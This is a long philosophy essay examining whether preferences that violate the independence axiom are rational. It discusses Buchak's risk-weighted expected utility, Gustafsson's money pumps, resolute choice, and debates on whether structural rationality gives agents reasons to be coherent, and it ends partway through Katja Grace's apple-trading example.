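In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends a theory on which preferences that violate the independence axiom can be rational. In expected utility theory, an agent's preferences depend on how much she values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is. Buchak adds a third attitude, how much weight the agent gives to what happens if things go badly compared with what happens if they go well. The resulting theory, risk-weighted expected utility, generalizes a 1982 proposal by the economist John Quiggin.

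For a lottery with two outcomes, where the better one has probability p, the value is

u(low) + r(p) · (u(high) − u(low)).

The agent starts from the worse outcome, which is the least she can get, and adds the possible improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of that improvement. The function r rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, she gives the improvement less weight than its probability, which makes her cautious. With more than two outcomes, she weights each improvement over the next-worst outcome by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

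The cautious chooser fits this theory if r(p) = (p + p³)/2 and her utility is simply the number of millions she receives:

- $1M for sure: 1
- 1/2 chance of $3M: r(1/2) × 3 = 0.3125 × 3 ≈ 0.94
- 1/3 chance of $3M: r(1/3) × 3 ≈ 0.185 × 3 ≈ 0.56
- 2/3 chance of $1M: r(2/3) × 1 ≈ 0.48

In the first choice, the agent takes the sure $1M, which has a value of 1 to her, over an alternative with a value of 0.94. In the second, she takes the 1/3 chance of $3M, with a value of 0.56, over an alternative with a value of 0.48. Each million is worth as much to her as the one before, so her caution is entirely due to r, the function that represents her attitude to risk.

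Buchak illustrates the theory with an agent called Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². Rhoda cannot have the cautious chooser's preferences, whatever her utilities. If u(0) = 0, the first preference requires u(3M) < 4u(1M), and the second requires u(3M) > 4u(1M). She can, however, have the Allais preferences. If u(1M) = 1 and u(5M) = 2, the certain million has a value of 1 and the gamble about 0.99, while the 10% chance of $5M has a value of 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1M about 0.012.

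Richard Pettigrew objects that Rhoda's valuations are poor estimates. Buchak explains the objection with two bets on a fair coin. One yields 100 units of utility if the coin lands heads, and the other yields 100 if it lands tails. Rhoda values each bet at 25, whereas an expected-utility maximizer values each at 50. Once the coin has landed, one bet is worth 100 and the other 0, so Rhoda's errors are 75 and 25, and the other agent's are 50 and 50. The squared errors add up to 6,250 for Rhoda and 5,000 for the other agent whichever way the coin lands, so Rhoda is certain to be less accurate.

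This is a sure loss of a kind, but Buchak points out that Rhoda does not *choose* anything dominated. If she can have 50 units for sure instead of either bet, she takes them, and neither bet would have been better in every case. The result also depends on squaring the errors, since without squaring, both agents' errors add up to 100. Rhoda also has a reason to reject the measure, because it counts overrating a bad result as no more serious than underrating a good one. Buchak adds that the value of an option is supposed to guide choice, not to predict how the option will turn out. Pettigrew's result therefore gives Rhoda a reason to change only if she wants her valuations to be accurate by that measure.

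### Paying to remove a choice

A simple money pump works on the cautious chooser if she doesn't look ahead. Suppose she will win $1M if a die shows 1 to 4, and nothing otherwise. Before the roll, a dealer offers, for a small fee, to replace the million with a fair coin toss for $3M. This turns her 2/3 chance of $1M into a 1/3 chance of $3M, which she prefers, so she pays. If the die then shows 1 to 4, she prefers a certain million to the coin toss and pays again to get it back. If the die shows 5 or 6, she wins nothing, as she would have without the trade, and has lost the first fee. If she looks ahead, she sees that she would not keep the coin toss, so she declines the first trade.

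Gustafsson has a pump that works on her *because* she looks ahead. She now starts with the coin-toss version. If the die shows 1 to 4, a fair coin decides whether she gets $3M or nothing, and if it shows 5 or 6, she gets nothing. After a roll of 1 to 4, the dealer will let her swap the coin toss for a certain $1M, free of charge. Before the roll, he offers to cancel that later swap for $1,000. Her possible plans lead to these results, each column having a probability of 1/3:

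| Plan | 1–4, then heads | 1–4, then tails | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to cancel the swap | $3M − $1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Don't pay, and swap after 1–4 | $1M | $1M | nothing |
| Don't pay, and never swap | $3M | nothing | nothing |

She knows that after a roll of 1 to 4 she would prefer the certain $1M. If she doesn't pay, she expects to swap, which leaves her with a 2/3 chance of $1M, which she values at 0.48. If she pays, she has a 1/3 chance of $3M less $1,000, which she values at about 0.55. So she pays, and she would pay up to about $74,000. But if she had refused to pay and never swapped, she would have had the same chance of $3M and been $1,000 richer however the die and the coin landed.

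*On The Independence Axiom* at first claimed that an agent who predicts her own later choices and plans around them is immune to money pumps. Thornley pointed out that this is wrong on the usual definition of a money pump. The $1,000 fee is a counterexample. The essay now credits him with the correction in a note, and it defends Independence violations by appealing to agents who stick to their plans.

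Gustafsson's argument relies on most of the assumptions behind the upfront pump, including decision-tree separability. It does not rely on Completeness or Transitivity when the agent strictly reverses her preference, as the cautious chooser does, so she cannot answer it by pointing out that preferential gaps may be rational. Gustafsson needs those two axioms only for the full version of Independence, which also rules out preferring X to Y while being indifferent between a mix of X with Z and the same mix of Y with Z. If we make X very slightly worse, an agent with these preferences still prefers it to Y but now prefers the mix containing Y. This is also a strict reversal, so the same pump applies.

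Gustafsson has a different pump for the Allais choices. A fair coin decides whether the agent holds the gamble or the 11% chance of $1M. After the toss, she can pay $1,000 to exchange the gamble for the certain million, or the 11% chance of $1M for the 10% chance of $5M. Suppose her preferences are strong enough that she would pay in either case. Before the toss, however, she has a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the exchanges. She foresees that she will spend $1,000 without improving these chances, so she pays $500 in advance to cancel the exchanges. The pump relies on her preferring to lose $500 rather than $1,000 when the chances of every prize are the same, a preference that even a very cautious person should have.

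### Hammond's result

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that the conflict between what the cautious chooser plans and what she later prefers is unavoidable for agents who violate Independence. As *On The Independence Axiom* presents his result, two conditions on choice over time together imply the axiom:

- **Sticking to plans.** The agent carries out whatever plan she judged best at the start.
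- **Looking only forward.** Her choice at any point depends only on what is still possible from there.

To see why, suppose an agent prefers X to Y. She will choose between them if some chance event occurs, and will get Z if it does not. If she looks only forward, she will choose X when the event occurs, just as she would if she were offered X and Y without an earlier gamble. If she also sticks to her plans, then choosing X must have been a best plan at the start. At that point, planning to choose X gives her a mix of X and Z, and planning to choose Y gives her a mix of Y and Z with the same probabilities. So she cannot prefer the mix containing Y. This rules out the cautious chooser's reversal, and a further step like the one with a slightly worse X gives the full axiom.

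The agent who pays $1,000 cannot carry out her preferred plan because she looks only forward. An agent who does not look only forward can carry it out, and Hammond's result does not count against her. Looking only forward is close to decision-tree separability, so the theorem and the money pump rest on the same assumption.

### Risks already borne

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina argued that an agent who violates Independence has no reason to consider only what can still happen. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for it than simply give it to either child. The coin comes up for Abigail, and her brother Benjamin protests that their mother prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. The mother answers that he has had his chance. She still has that preference, but the first toss has satisfied it.

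Machina argues that a risk can still matter after it has passed, because the agent has run it. On this view, after a roll of 1 to 4 the cautious chooser should go on comparing whole lotteries, including the 1/3 chance of nothing that she ran when the die was rolled. If she takes the million, the whole lottery is a 2/3 chance of $1M, and if she keeps the coin toss, it is a 1/3 chance of $3M. She prefers the second, so she keeps the coin toss. She can predict this beforehand, so she has no reason to pay the dealer.

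Scott Garrabrant, whose comment the essay quotes, makes a related complaint about utility theory in general. He says the arguments for it assume that whenever you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. He thinks this is a mistake.

The mother's reply is convincing partly because she cares about fairness. If "Abigail has the treat after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Abigail has the treat because her mother picked her", the mother need not violate Independence. The cautious chooser cannot defend her preferences this way, because ending up with nothing feels the same to her however it happens.

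She would also need to keep an accurate record of her past risks. Suppose she had a chance q of reaching the choice between the coin toss and the million, and would otherwise have got nothing. With the risk function above, she takes the million if q is more than about 0.89 and keeps the coin toss if it is less. So if two people with her preferences faced this choice, one should take the million because her earlier risk of getting nothing was 10%, while the other should keep the coin toss because hers was 12%. Their choices are consistent, but it is hard to see why either should care about the difference once the risk has passed.

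### The resolute chooser

Edward McClennen defended a different way of sticking to plans, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). If the cautious chooser were resolute, she would adopt the plan "don't pay, and never swap" and turn down the million after a roll of 1 to 4. *On The Independence Axiom* compares this to any commitment that was worth making but becomes burdensome to keep.

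Gustafsson asks what the agent prefers when she turns down the million. If she still prefers the million, he thinks she is irrational, because she is acting against a preference that already takes account of everything she cares about. If adopting the plan has made her prefer the coin toss, she does nothing irrational at that moment, but she has avoided the loss by giving up a preference she was supposed to be defending. Her critic wanted to show that her original preferences were irrational, and he seems to be right if she has to change them to avoid a sure loss.

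She might say that she cannot swap once she has adopted the plan. Gustafsson replies that people who adopt plans can usually still abandon them. And if she can bind herself, or change her preferences at will, she has an option that the original problem did not include. We can add that option, but we can also attach a cost to it. If binding herself costs $2,000, she will do better to pay the dealer his $1,000.

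An agent can avoid both sides of Gustafsson's dilemma by adopting a milder form of resoluteness, on which she sticks to her plan unless she prefers to leave it. The graduate does something close to this when she refuses law minus $500. This policy never makes an agent act against a preference, but it doesn't help the cautious chooser, because after the roll she prefers to leave her plan.

One good reply on her behalf compares the resolute chooser with someone who looks ahead and knows she would swap. After a roll of 1 to 4, both face the same coin toss, but the resolute chooser has $1,000 more because the other person has already paid to cancel the swap. The resolute chooser is better off both before and after the roll. According to Buchak, the philosopher David Gauthier recommends resoluteness in this kind of case. He thinks people should normally predict their later choices and adapt to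 them, but should stick to a plan when adapting would leave them worse off throughout.

Gustafsson replies that once the die has been rolled and the resolute chooser has kept her money, the fee is no longer at stake. She is now choosing between the coin toss and a million, and she prefers the million. The benefits of being resolute explain why she would want to be resolute, but they do not show that keeping the plan is rational when she could have an option she prefers.

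A stronger reply is to question Gustafsson's assumption that, after the roll, the agent ranks the coin toss and the million as she would if she had just come across them. She might instead always rank whole plans, including the parts that chance has already settled. She would then prefer "never swap" both before and after the roll, so she would neither act against her preference nor change it. This combines McClennen's advice with Machina's view of past risks.

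Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake. In his view, her reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply after the roll, and having adopted it is not itself a reason to continue. But he admits that this restricts *what* a rational person may care about, and so goes beyond a purely formal theory of decision. The original criticism of the cautious chooser was that her preferences were inconsistent. If she ranks whole plans, her preferences are consistent over time, so Gustafsson has to argue instead that she cares about the wrong things. He may be right, but someone who doesn't mind violating the axioms need not agree.

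*On The Independence Axiom* gives a different example of an agent who ranks whole plans, one who maximizes the long-run growth rate of her wealth. The idea comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. According to the essay, she violates Independence because her utility function depends on the kind of bets she faces. It is the logarithm of wealth for bets that multiply her wealth, and wealth itself for bets that add to it. But in each setting she maximizes the expected value of a fixed function, so her preferences there satisfy Independence and she does not share the cautious chooser's problem.

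### Turning down free information

Briggs (2015) raises a different objection to Buchak's theory in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, arguing that agents who violate the Sure-Thing Principle, Savage's counterpart of Independence, can end up following dominated strategies. Buchak sets out the main example in her reply, and it is easy to follow using the Allais tickets.

Rhoda is about to choose between the certain million and the gamble. Someone offers to tell her first whether her ticket is among numbers 1 to 11, and to give her a small bonus for listening. If her ticket is not among them, both options pay a million and her choice does not matter. If it is, she chooses between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of $5M. With the utilities above, that chance is worth about 1.65 to her, so she would take it. Accepting the information thus amounts to choosing the gamble plus the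 bonus, which she likes less than the certain million, so she turns down both the information and the bonus.

Yet she could have listened, taken the bonus, and chosen the million anyway. On every ticket, that would have been better than what she did. Buchak replies that this strategy is not available to an agent who predicts her later choices. When Rhoda decides whether to listen, she cannot yet make the later choice, and she knows how she will make it. Briggs answers that a strategy can be available even if Rhoda can never choose all of it at once, because she only has to perform two actions, each of which she can perform when the time comes.

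Buchak thinks the disagreement depends on what an agent is. One might see a person as a series of selves, each of which makes its own decisions and can influence the others only in much the way that she can influence other people. It then makes sense to treat later choices as fixed, and Rhoda's two selves are like two players in a game who reach a result that is worse for both than another they could have reached. Most theorists think such players can each be rational, since each does the best she can given what the other will do. Alternatively, one might see the person as a single agent who acts over time and can choose whole strategies. Rhoda should then listen, take the bonus and stick with the million. Buchak does not choose between these views, but says that neither implies that Rhoda is irrational.

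This is a good reply to the charge that Rhoda *acts* irrationally, but it does not answer Gustafsson, who criticizes the agent's preferences rather than her choices. The comparison with two players also defends Rhoda less well than it seems to. Two people usually reach a result that is bad for both because they want different things, but Rhoda's two selves have the same preferences about outcomes and lotteries, and differ only in what they know. If both selves maximized the expected value of the same utility function, and their beliefs changed only because of the new information, they would not conflict and would take both the information and the bonus.

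Buchak accepts that her theory has a drawback here. Its supporters cannot hold both that agents should predict and adapt to their later choices and that it is irrational for an agent to do worse over time than she could have.

### What the cautious chooser has to give up

Some drawbacks of Rhoda's attitude to risk don't involve dealers. Briggs points out that expected-utility maximizers can simplify a decision by working out the value of one part and then treating it as a single outcome. Buchak discusses Briggs's example of someone deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that might be cursed and might come with a free topping. Rhoda can consider the cursed and uncursed cases separately, because every cursed result is worse than every uncursed one. She can't do the same with the cases with and without a topping, because both include good and bad results. Buchak accepts that this makes decisions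 harder, but thinks the simplification Rhoda can use is the natural one, since the curse matters more than the topping.

The problem of the $1,000 fee is more serious, because it affects the reason the cautious chooser gave for her preferences. She said that she did not want to risk getting nothing when she could have a million for certain. But to avoid the fee without binding herself or changing her preferences, she must be ready to refuse a certain million after a roll of 1 to 4 and toss a coin instead. Her original reason is therefore incomplete. She has to say that she cares about how the chances are spread from the beginning of the decision problem, and that certainty matters much less to her if she reaches it only after running a risk.

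She then has to decide where a decision problem begins. If the problem begins with the roll of the die, she refuses the million, but if it begins after the roll, she takes it. If it includes every earlier gamble that could have left her with nothing, a sure million may never count as sure, and she will hardly ever act on her preference for safety. She can avoid these difficulties by considering only what can still happen and paying the fee. She then keeps both of her original preferences and her reason for them, but she must accept that she will sometimes pay to stop herself from making a choice that she could have avoided for free.

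## Whether there is a reason to be coherent

The cautious chooser can keep her preferences if she is willing to pay a fee now and then. Even if her critic convinces her that they are incoherent, and therefore irrational, she can still ask why she should change them. The case against her assumed that anyone who is irrational has a reason to change, but the money-pump arguments do not support that assumption. Philosophers have debated this assumption mostly using examples about beliefs and intentions, while economists have debated a related question about choices.

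### Fitting together and responding to reasons

A shopper intends to go to the supermarket today. She believes that she will get there only if she gets on her bike now, but she does not intend to get on her bike. We can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing whether she needs any groceries. By contrast, a man who intends to bet his life savings on a horse race may have beliefs and intentions that fit together perfectly, but his plan is still bad because he has strong reasons not to carry it out.

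The shopper is structurally irrational and the gambler is substantively irrational, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023). Benjamin Kiesewetter and Alex Worsnip, who wrote the entry, hold opposing views about how the two kinds of irrationality are related. They say that structural irrationality usually lies in a combination of attitudes, and that people can recognize it without agreeing on which attitude is at fault. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate but that income tax is legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but both can see that he should not hold the two together. They don't need to know anything about Ravi's circumstances to see this, and the same pattern would be wrong if his beliefs were about something else.

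A person can be coherent and still have a reason to change. *Is rationality normative?* (Broome 2007) discusses Hume's remark that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. Hume meant that the faculty of reason does not forbid this preference. He could still have agreed that the preference is immoral and that anyone who has it has a reason to lose it. The axioms raise the opposite question of whether someone can be incoherent and have no reason to change.

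### Reasons out of nothing

In an example adapted from Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible. She believes that this requires a cleaver, but she does not intend to use one. Jo is incoherent in the same way as the shopper. If being incoherent always meant going against a reason, Jo would have a reason to use a cleaver, and she would have created it herself by planning the murder. Philosophers call creating a reason in this way *bootstrapping*.

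Niko Kolodny's *Why Be Rational?* (2005) uses bootstrapping to argue that there need not be any reason to be structurally rational. On his view, rational requirements apply to particular attitudes: if you believe you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend to do it. Suppose Ava, an environmental activist, believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. If this requirement always came with a reason, her belief would give her a reason to intend to do so.

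One answer is that rationality forbids only the combination of believing you ought to do something and not intending to do it. Ava can then comply by either forming the intention or giving up the belief. Philosophers call this the *wide-scope* reading, and Kolodny's the *narrow-scope* reading. Kolodny objects that the two ways of complying are not equivalent, because Ava can sensibly reason from "I ought to do this" to an intention, but not from "I don't intend to do this" to "so it isn't true that I ought to".

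Joseph Raz argued in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005) that the wide-scope reading does not prevent bootstrapping either. He assumed that if you have a reason to do something, you have a reason to do whatever would help you do it. Suppose Ava has a reason to avoid the forbidden combination. Forming the intention would be a completely effective way to avoid it, so she would have a reason to form the intention. Raz thought that incoherent people may be reasoning badly, but he did not think they must be ignoring a reason to be coherent. Some philosophers reject his principle about helpful means. A similar argument needs only the weaker principle that if you have a reason to do something, you have a reason to do whatever is *necessary* for it. That argument applies if Ava is psychologically unable to give up her belief.

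Kolodny still has to explain why the demands of rationality feel so authoritative. Suppose a man believes he ought to see a dentist but does not intend to go. He feels he ought to make an appointment, and he would probably agree if we told him it would be irrational not to. On Kolodny's account, the pressure comes from the reasons he thinks he has, such as the state of his teeth. If his teeth are fine, he may have no reason to go, but he will feel the same pressure. So when we tell him he is being irrational, we are pointing out what he should do given how things seem to him.

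Kolodny calls this the Transparency Account. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that it fails to explain why rationality seems to have authority, and proposes instead that rationality has genuine authority. One difficulty arises if the shopper thinks she has no more reason to go to the supermarket than to stay at home. Her intention to go still clashes with her failure to intend to get on her bike, but she does not believe that she ought to do either. Broome says more generally in *Reasons and rationality* that intending to do what you believe you ought to do is only one of many requirements of rationality.

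Even if the account is incomplete, it suggests that when someone breaks an axiom, it is useful to ask which of her own beliefs about reasons or value, if any, she is going against. If she is going against one, she should feel some pressure to change. If not, the critic needs another explanation of why she has any reason to follow the axiom.

### Requirements without reasons

Broome thinks that rationality has requirements, but he does not know whether they give us reasons. He compares rationality with Catholicism, which requires people not to eat meat on Fridays. We can ask whether anyone has a reason to follow that rule. Similarly, rationality might require us to obey an axiom even if we have no reason to obey it.

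Broome distinguishes three claims about what follows if rationality requires you to do something:

- *Strong*: you ought to do it, because rationality requires it.
- *Medium*: the fact that rationality requires it is a reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it. If having contradictory beliefs would somehow prevent a war, for example, you might have more reason to have them.
- *Weak*: there is some reason to do it, but that reason need not be the fact that rationality requires it.

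Broome is inclined to believe the medium claim but finds no satisfactory argument even for the weak one. One argument would be that attitudes are reasons for other attitudes. If you believe that it is raining and that the snow will melt if it rains, these beliefs might together give you reason to believe that the snow will melt. Broome replies that this assumes what it was supposed to prove. He adds that his failure to explain why we have reason to be rational doesn't show that there is no explanation, since it is also hard to explain why we have reason to be moral, and we surely do. He also calls himself agnostic in his comment on Raz, *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*

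Others have tried to derive a reason to be coherent from something else we have reason to want, such as governing our own lives, being intelligible to other people, or being agents at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have to show that coherence is always necessary for the goal they choose, or at least always helps, and that we always have a reason to want that goal. So far, no one has clearly shown both. Coherence may be a useful habit, but this does not mean that a person has a reason to be coherent when it would do no good.

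A defender could instead say that we have reason to be coherent for its own sake, and that asking for a further reason is like asking why we should be moral. Critics reply that valuing coherence for its own sake seems fetishistic, and that the reason to be coherent is much less self-evident than the reason to be moral. Kolodny adds that we do not normally consider coherence when we make up our minds. We decide whether it will rain by looking at the clouds, and it would be odd to count "this would fit with my other beliefs" as a separate point in favour of rain.

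### Rationality as responding to reasons

If being rational means responding correctly to your reasons, then you always have a reason to do what rationality requires. Broome objects that if the fish on your plate contains salmonella, you have a reason not to eat it, but you aren't irrational to eat it if you have no way of knowing this. Kiesewetter, in *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), and Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), answer that rationality concerns only the reasons available to you, and you had no available reason to leave the fish.

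They must then explain why the shopper and Ravi seem to be making a distinctive kind of mistake. Kiesewetter answers that an agent's reasons can never sufficiently support all the attitudes in an incoherent combination. If Ravi believes that income tax is legitimate and also that it isn't, his evidence cannot sufficiently support both beliefs. So we can tell that he has failed to respond to his reasons without knowing which belief is wrong.

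The shopper example is harder for this view to explain. Suppose she may reasonably either go to the supermarket or stay at home. She is then permitted to intend to go, and also permitted not to intend to get on her bike. Her belief that she needs the bike is well supported, so none of her attitudes goes against her reasons, but the combination still seems irrational.

Lord suggests that once she intends to go, her reasons change, and she now has to intend to take the bike. Kiesewetter answers that keeping an intention one will not carry out risks wasting resources. She might write a shopping list for a trip she'll never make, or turn down an invitation because she expects to be out. Both philosophers look for something that counts against her attitudes besides the fact that they clash. If waste is the problem, it is doubtful that she has done anything wrong when she wastes nothing.

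On this approach, people who violate the axioms have a reason to change if they are irrational, but it is harder to show that they are irrational. A critic can no longer just point to a pattern in their preferences and must show that their reasons could not support all the preferences in that pattern.

### Coherence as a separate demand

Worsnip argues in *Fitting Things Together* (2021) that structural and substantive rationality are both genuine and that neither can explain the other. He thinks it is a mistake to have attitudes that don't "fit together right" (Way's phrase, in a 2022 review of the book), even if your reasons permit each of them.

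Worsnip also has a test for incoherence. A combination of attitudes is incoherent if having them includes being disposed to revise at least one of them when you are fully aware that you have them all. Suppose the shopper thinks, "I'm going to the supermarket, I can't get there unless I get on my bike now, and I'm not going to get on my bike." If she feels no tendency to change any of this, we would doubt that she really intends to go. But some people seem to do what they fully realize they ought not to do, and philosophers who reject classical logic may hold contradictory beliefs without any tendency to give them up. Worsnip must either deny that these people have the attitudes they seem to have or accept that those attitudes are coherent.

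Worsnip denies that he needs one general reason to be rational. Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023) explain in *Notes to Structural Rationality* that it is enough if there is some reason to comply with each requirement. Worsnip suggests that the requirements give us reasons to treat incoherent combinations as ruled out when we deliberate. This avoids the problem about Jo. When she deliberates, she has a reason not to combine her plan with a refusal to use a cleaver, but this is not a reason to use one.

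Brown (2024), in *Is rationality normative for reasoning?*, accepts that such a view might answer the arguments against the authority of rationality. But he argues that it conflicts with the original motivations for thinking that rationality has any authority, and that its supporters give no independent reason to believe it. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) defends the authority of structural rationality by arguing that coherence has an important role in theories of rationality, justification and responsiveness to evidence, but cannot be isolated from the other things that matter in those theories. This would give a violator less reason to care about an axiom by itself, because her critic would also have to show how obeying it contributes to something else that matters.

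### Consistent with what?

Many economists call a person rational if her observable choices are consistent with one another. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that this idea is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives or values.

In one of his examples, a dinner guest declines the last apple in a fruit basket, though she would have taken one if there had been two. Her choices violate a standard condition: if you choose an option from a larger set, you should still choose it when some of the other options are removed. But she is being polite, and only wants an apple if she can leave one for someone else. The same choices would be puzzling if she cared only about eating fruit.

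The guest's choices are consistent if we treat taking the last apple and taking one of two as different options. But, as Sen points out, we have to know what she cares about to know that this difference matters. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, he includes the independence axiom and the Sure-Thing Principle among the conditions that cannot be defended without referring to something outside the choices themselves.

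Robert Sugden's *Why Be Consistent?* (1985) also argues that choices are consistent only relative to some purpose outside them. A theory that Sugden developed with Graham Loomes shows how this can make circular preferences look sensible. They supposed that people care about how what they get compares with what they would have got from the option they turned down. Consider three gambles on the roll of a die:

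| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Y | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Z | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

Suppose someone would rather risk two small regrets than one big one. If she chooses Y over X, she might miss out on $2,000. If she chooses X over Y, she is more likely to regret it, but she can miss out on only $1,000, so she prefers X to Y. For the same reason, she prefers Y to Z, and Z to X. If she cared only about the money, she would have no grounds for any of these preferences, because every gamble gives her the same chances of the same prizes. But when she has only two gambles to choose from, following each preference is a good way to avoid big regrets. As with the guest's apples, we can remove the circle in her preferences by including her regrets in the outcomes, but first we have to know that she has them.

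### The candidate with circular preferences

Of the axioms, transitivity looks most like a requirement of coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists circular preferences as an example of structural irrationality. In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018) ask whether reasoning can give people transitive preferences and consistent beliefs.

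The university candidate may well hold contradictory beliefs. She thinks that the steps from assistant to associate professor and from associate to full professor are each worth more than $500 a year to her, but that together they are worth less than $1,000. If she also believes that the value of the two steps together is the sum of their separate values, at least one of these beliefs must be false, so she has an ordinary reason to reconsider them.

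The woman choosing Christmas ornaments does not contradict herself in this way. In each comparison, she correctly believes that the box she prefers has one ball in a nicer shade than the other box does. She contradicts herself only if she also believes that each preferred box is better overall and that betterness cannot go in a circle.

In a well-known case, good grounds for each belief seem to excuse an inconsistent set of beliefs, which suggests that good grounds for each preference might excuse an inconsistent set of preferences. An author has good evidence for every claim in her book. She also has good evidence that a long book will contain some mistake, and says so in the preface. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but many philosophers think it is reasonable for her to hold them. The comparison is imperfect because the author can carry on with her life while holding these beliefs, whereas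 the woman with the ornaments may be stuck if she has to choose among all three boxes.

Suppose, though, that the candidate is incoherent. She has her professorship for life, the dean has retired, and she will never have to choose between the contracts again. Suppose also that there is no single correct way to weigh a title against a salary, so each of her three preferences would be reasonable by itself. Does she have a reason to change her preferences?

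She will not lose any money, and the value of titles and salaries does not determine which preference she should give up. The only remaining reason to change her preferences would be that they are incoherent. Kolodny and Raz deny that this has to be a reason, and Broome cannot show that it is one. Worsnip could say that she should rule out this combination of preferences when she deliberates about contracts, but she has no more deliberating to do. So on Kolodny's view or Raz's, she can be irrational without having any reason to change.

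Kiesewetter and Lord would not describe her this way, because on their view she is irrational only if she fails to respond to her reasons. They could say that her first two preferences change her reasons for the third, or that her preferences might lead her to waste money. The first answer looks like bootstrapping, since preferences she was merely permitted to have would now require her to have another. The second answer depended on the dean. If neither answer works, they should conclude that she isn't irrational. So if the pattern in her preferences is enough to make her irrational, she may have no reason to care, and if she can be irrational only when she has a reason to change her preferences, her critic has to find that reason before he can call her irrational.

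### The graduate and the cautious chooser

The graduate who cannot rank law and the clarinet is harder to accuse of incoherence, because her attitudes match her beliefs. She believes that neither career is better and that they are not exactly equal in value, so she has no preference between them and is not indifferent. If she formed a preference to satisfy Completeness, she would prefer a career that she does not think is better.

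Completeness also differs in form from the requirements that the shopper and Ravi violate, because they can become coherent by dropping an attitude, while the graduate has to add one. The nearest parallel among beliefs is the requirement to believe what follows from your other beliefs. But Broome's version of this requirement covers only conclusions that matter to you and that follow from beliefs you already have, and none of the graduate's existing attitudes commits her to a ranking of the two careers.

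Suppose that she nevertheless has a reason to satisfy the axiom. By Raz's principle, she has a reason to prefer law, because this would fill the gap. She has the same reason to prefer the clarinet, and the same reason to be indifferent. None of these reasons has anything to do with law or music, so they cannot help her decide. Kolodny had the same worry about coherence as a consideration in deliberation.

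Kiesewetter and Lord can go further in her defence and say that if her reasons neither favour one career nor make the two equally good, having no ranking may be the correct response to those reasons. Some philosophers similarly argue that when evidence does not support a precise degree of belief, we should have an imprecise one. Worsnip's test also favours her, because she has thought about the two careers for months, knows she has not ranked them, and feels no tendency to settle the matter by changing an attitude. She would be incoherent if she believed that law was better all things considered and still had no preference for it, but she could resolve that incoherence without ranking every pair of options.

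The cautious chooser thinks that being able to guarantee a million is a reason to take the million, and her preferences follow from this. She does not accept the view that the prizes she might win in other events give her no reason to choose one way or the other in this event. If she did, her preferences would go against it. Many people find this view plausible, and someone who accepts it but still makes the Allais choices has a good reason to think again.

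She may be wrong about that. Kiesewetter and Lord would ask whether her reasons support giving so much weight to a guarantee, and the answer depends on whether the spread of possible results matters in itself. Her critic thinks it doesn't, but he cannot show this by pointing to a clash between her attitudes. People can agree that Ravi is incoherent even if they disagree about taxes. But those who disagree about the importance of guarantees will usually also disagree about whether the cautious chooser is irrational, which suggests that the criticism of her is substantive. Gustafsson's reply to the agent who ranks whole plans is substantive too, since he admits that it restricts what a rational person may care about.

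Some philosophers, such as Darwall, count maximizing expected utility, given our degrees of belief and preferences, as a requirement of coherence. But no utility function fits the cautious chooser's preferences, so we would first need to show that coherence requires her to have one.

Sen's approach gives the critic a clearer objection, but only against some people. If the cautious chooser were making a very long series of small gambles and wanted as much money on average as possible, her preference for safety would defeat her purpose, since an even chance of $3M is worth $1.5M on average. But if she is choosing once and wants to be sure of leaving with something whenever she can, taking the million serves her purpose, and it is consistent for her to gamble when no option guarantees her anything.

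Worsnip's test gives a similar result. She understands the proof that no utility function fits her preferences, and she still has no inclination to change either of them. If she is reporting her attitudes correctly, her preferences are not incoherent by this test. This is only weak evidence in her favour, because someone who calmly accepts a contradiction would also pass.

A critic might look for the clash in how her preferences change over time. Some philosophers accept a requirement not to abandon one's intentions arbitrarily. She might violate it if she intended to keep the coin toss and then swapped it for a million after the die was rolled, though she could say that the roll gave her a good reason to reconsider. If she instead pays $1,000 to cancel the swap, she does not violate the requirement, because she knows in advance that she would take the million and so never forms the intention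 to keep the coin toss.

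## What in an agent's own motives the axioms could appeal to

The cautious chooser can accept that no utility function fits her preferences and still not want to change them. But she wants other things, such as money. A critic who cannot convince her that coherence matters in itself can try to show that something she already cares about gives her a motive to obey the axioms.

### An apple for one dollar or for two

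The obvious motive for an agent to obey the axioms is her dislike of losing money. Katja Grace, in *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?*, doubts that this is enough. In Arbital's version of the money pump, a diner with circular preferences about pizza toppings keeps swapping slices until she has the one she started with and a cent less. Grace replies that the diner lost the cent through swaps that she herself counted as improvements, and asks why she should change her preferences because of the cent and ignore the improvements.

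Grace then considers an agent who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This agent can make either of these series of trades without minding any of them:

- **Losing apples.** She has four apples. She sells two for $1 each and spends the $2 on one apple, which leaves her with three. She does the same again and has two.
- **Gaining apples.** She has two apples. She sells one for $2 and buys two for $1 each, which gives her three. She does the same again and has four.

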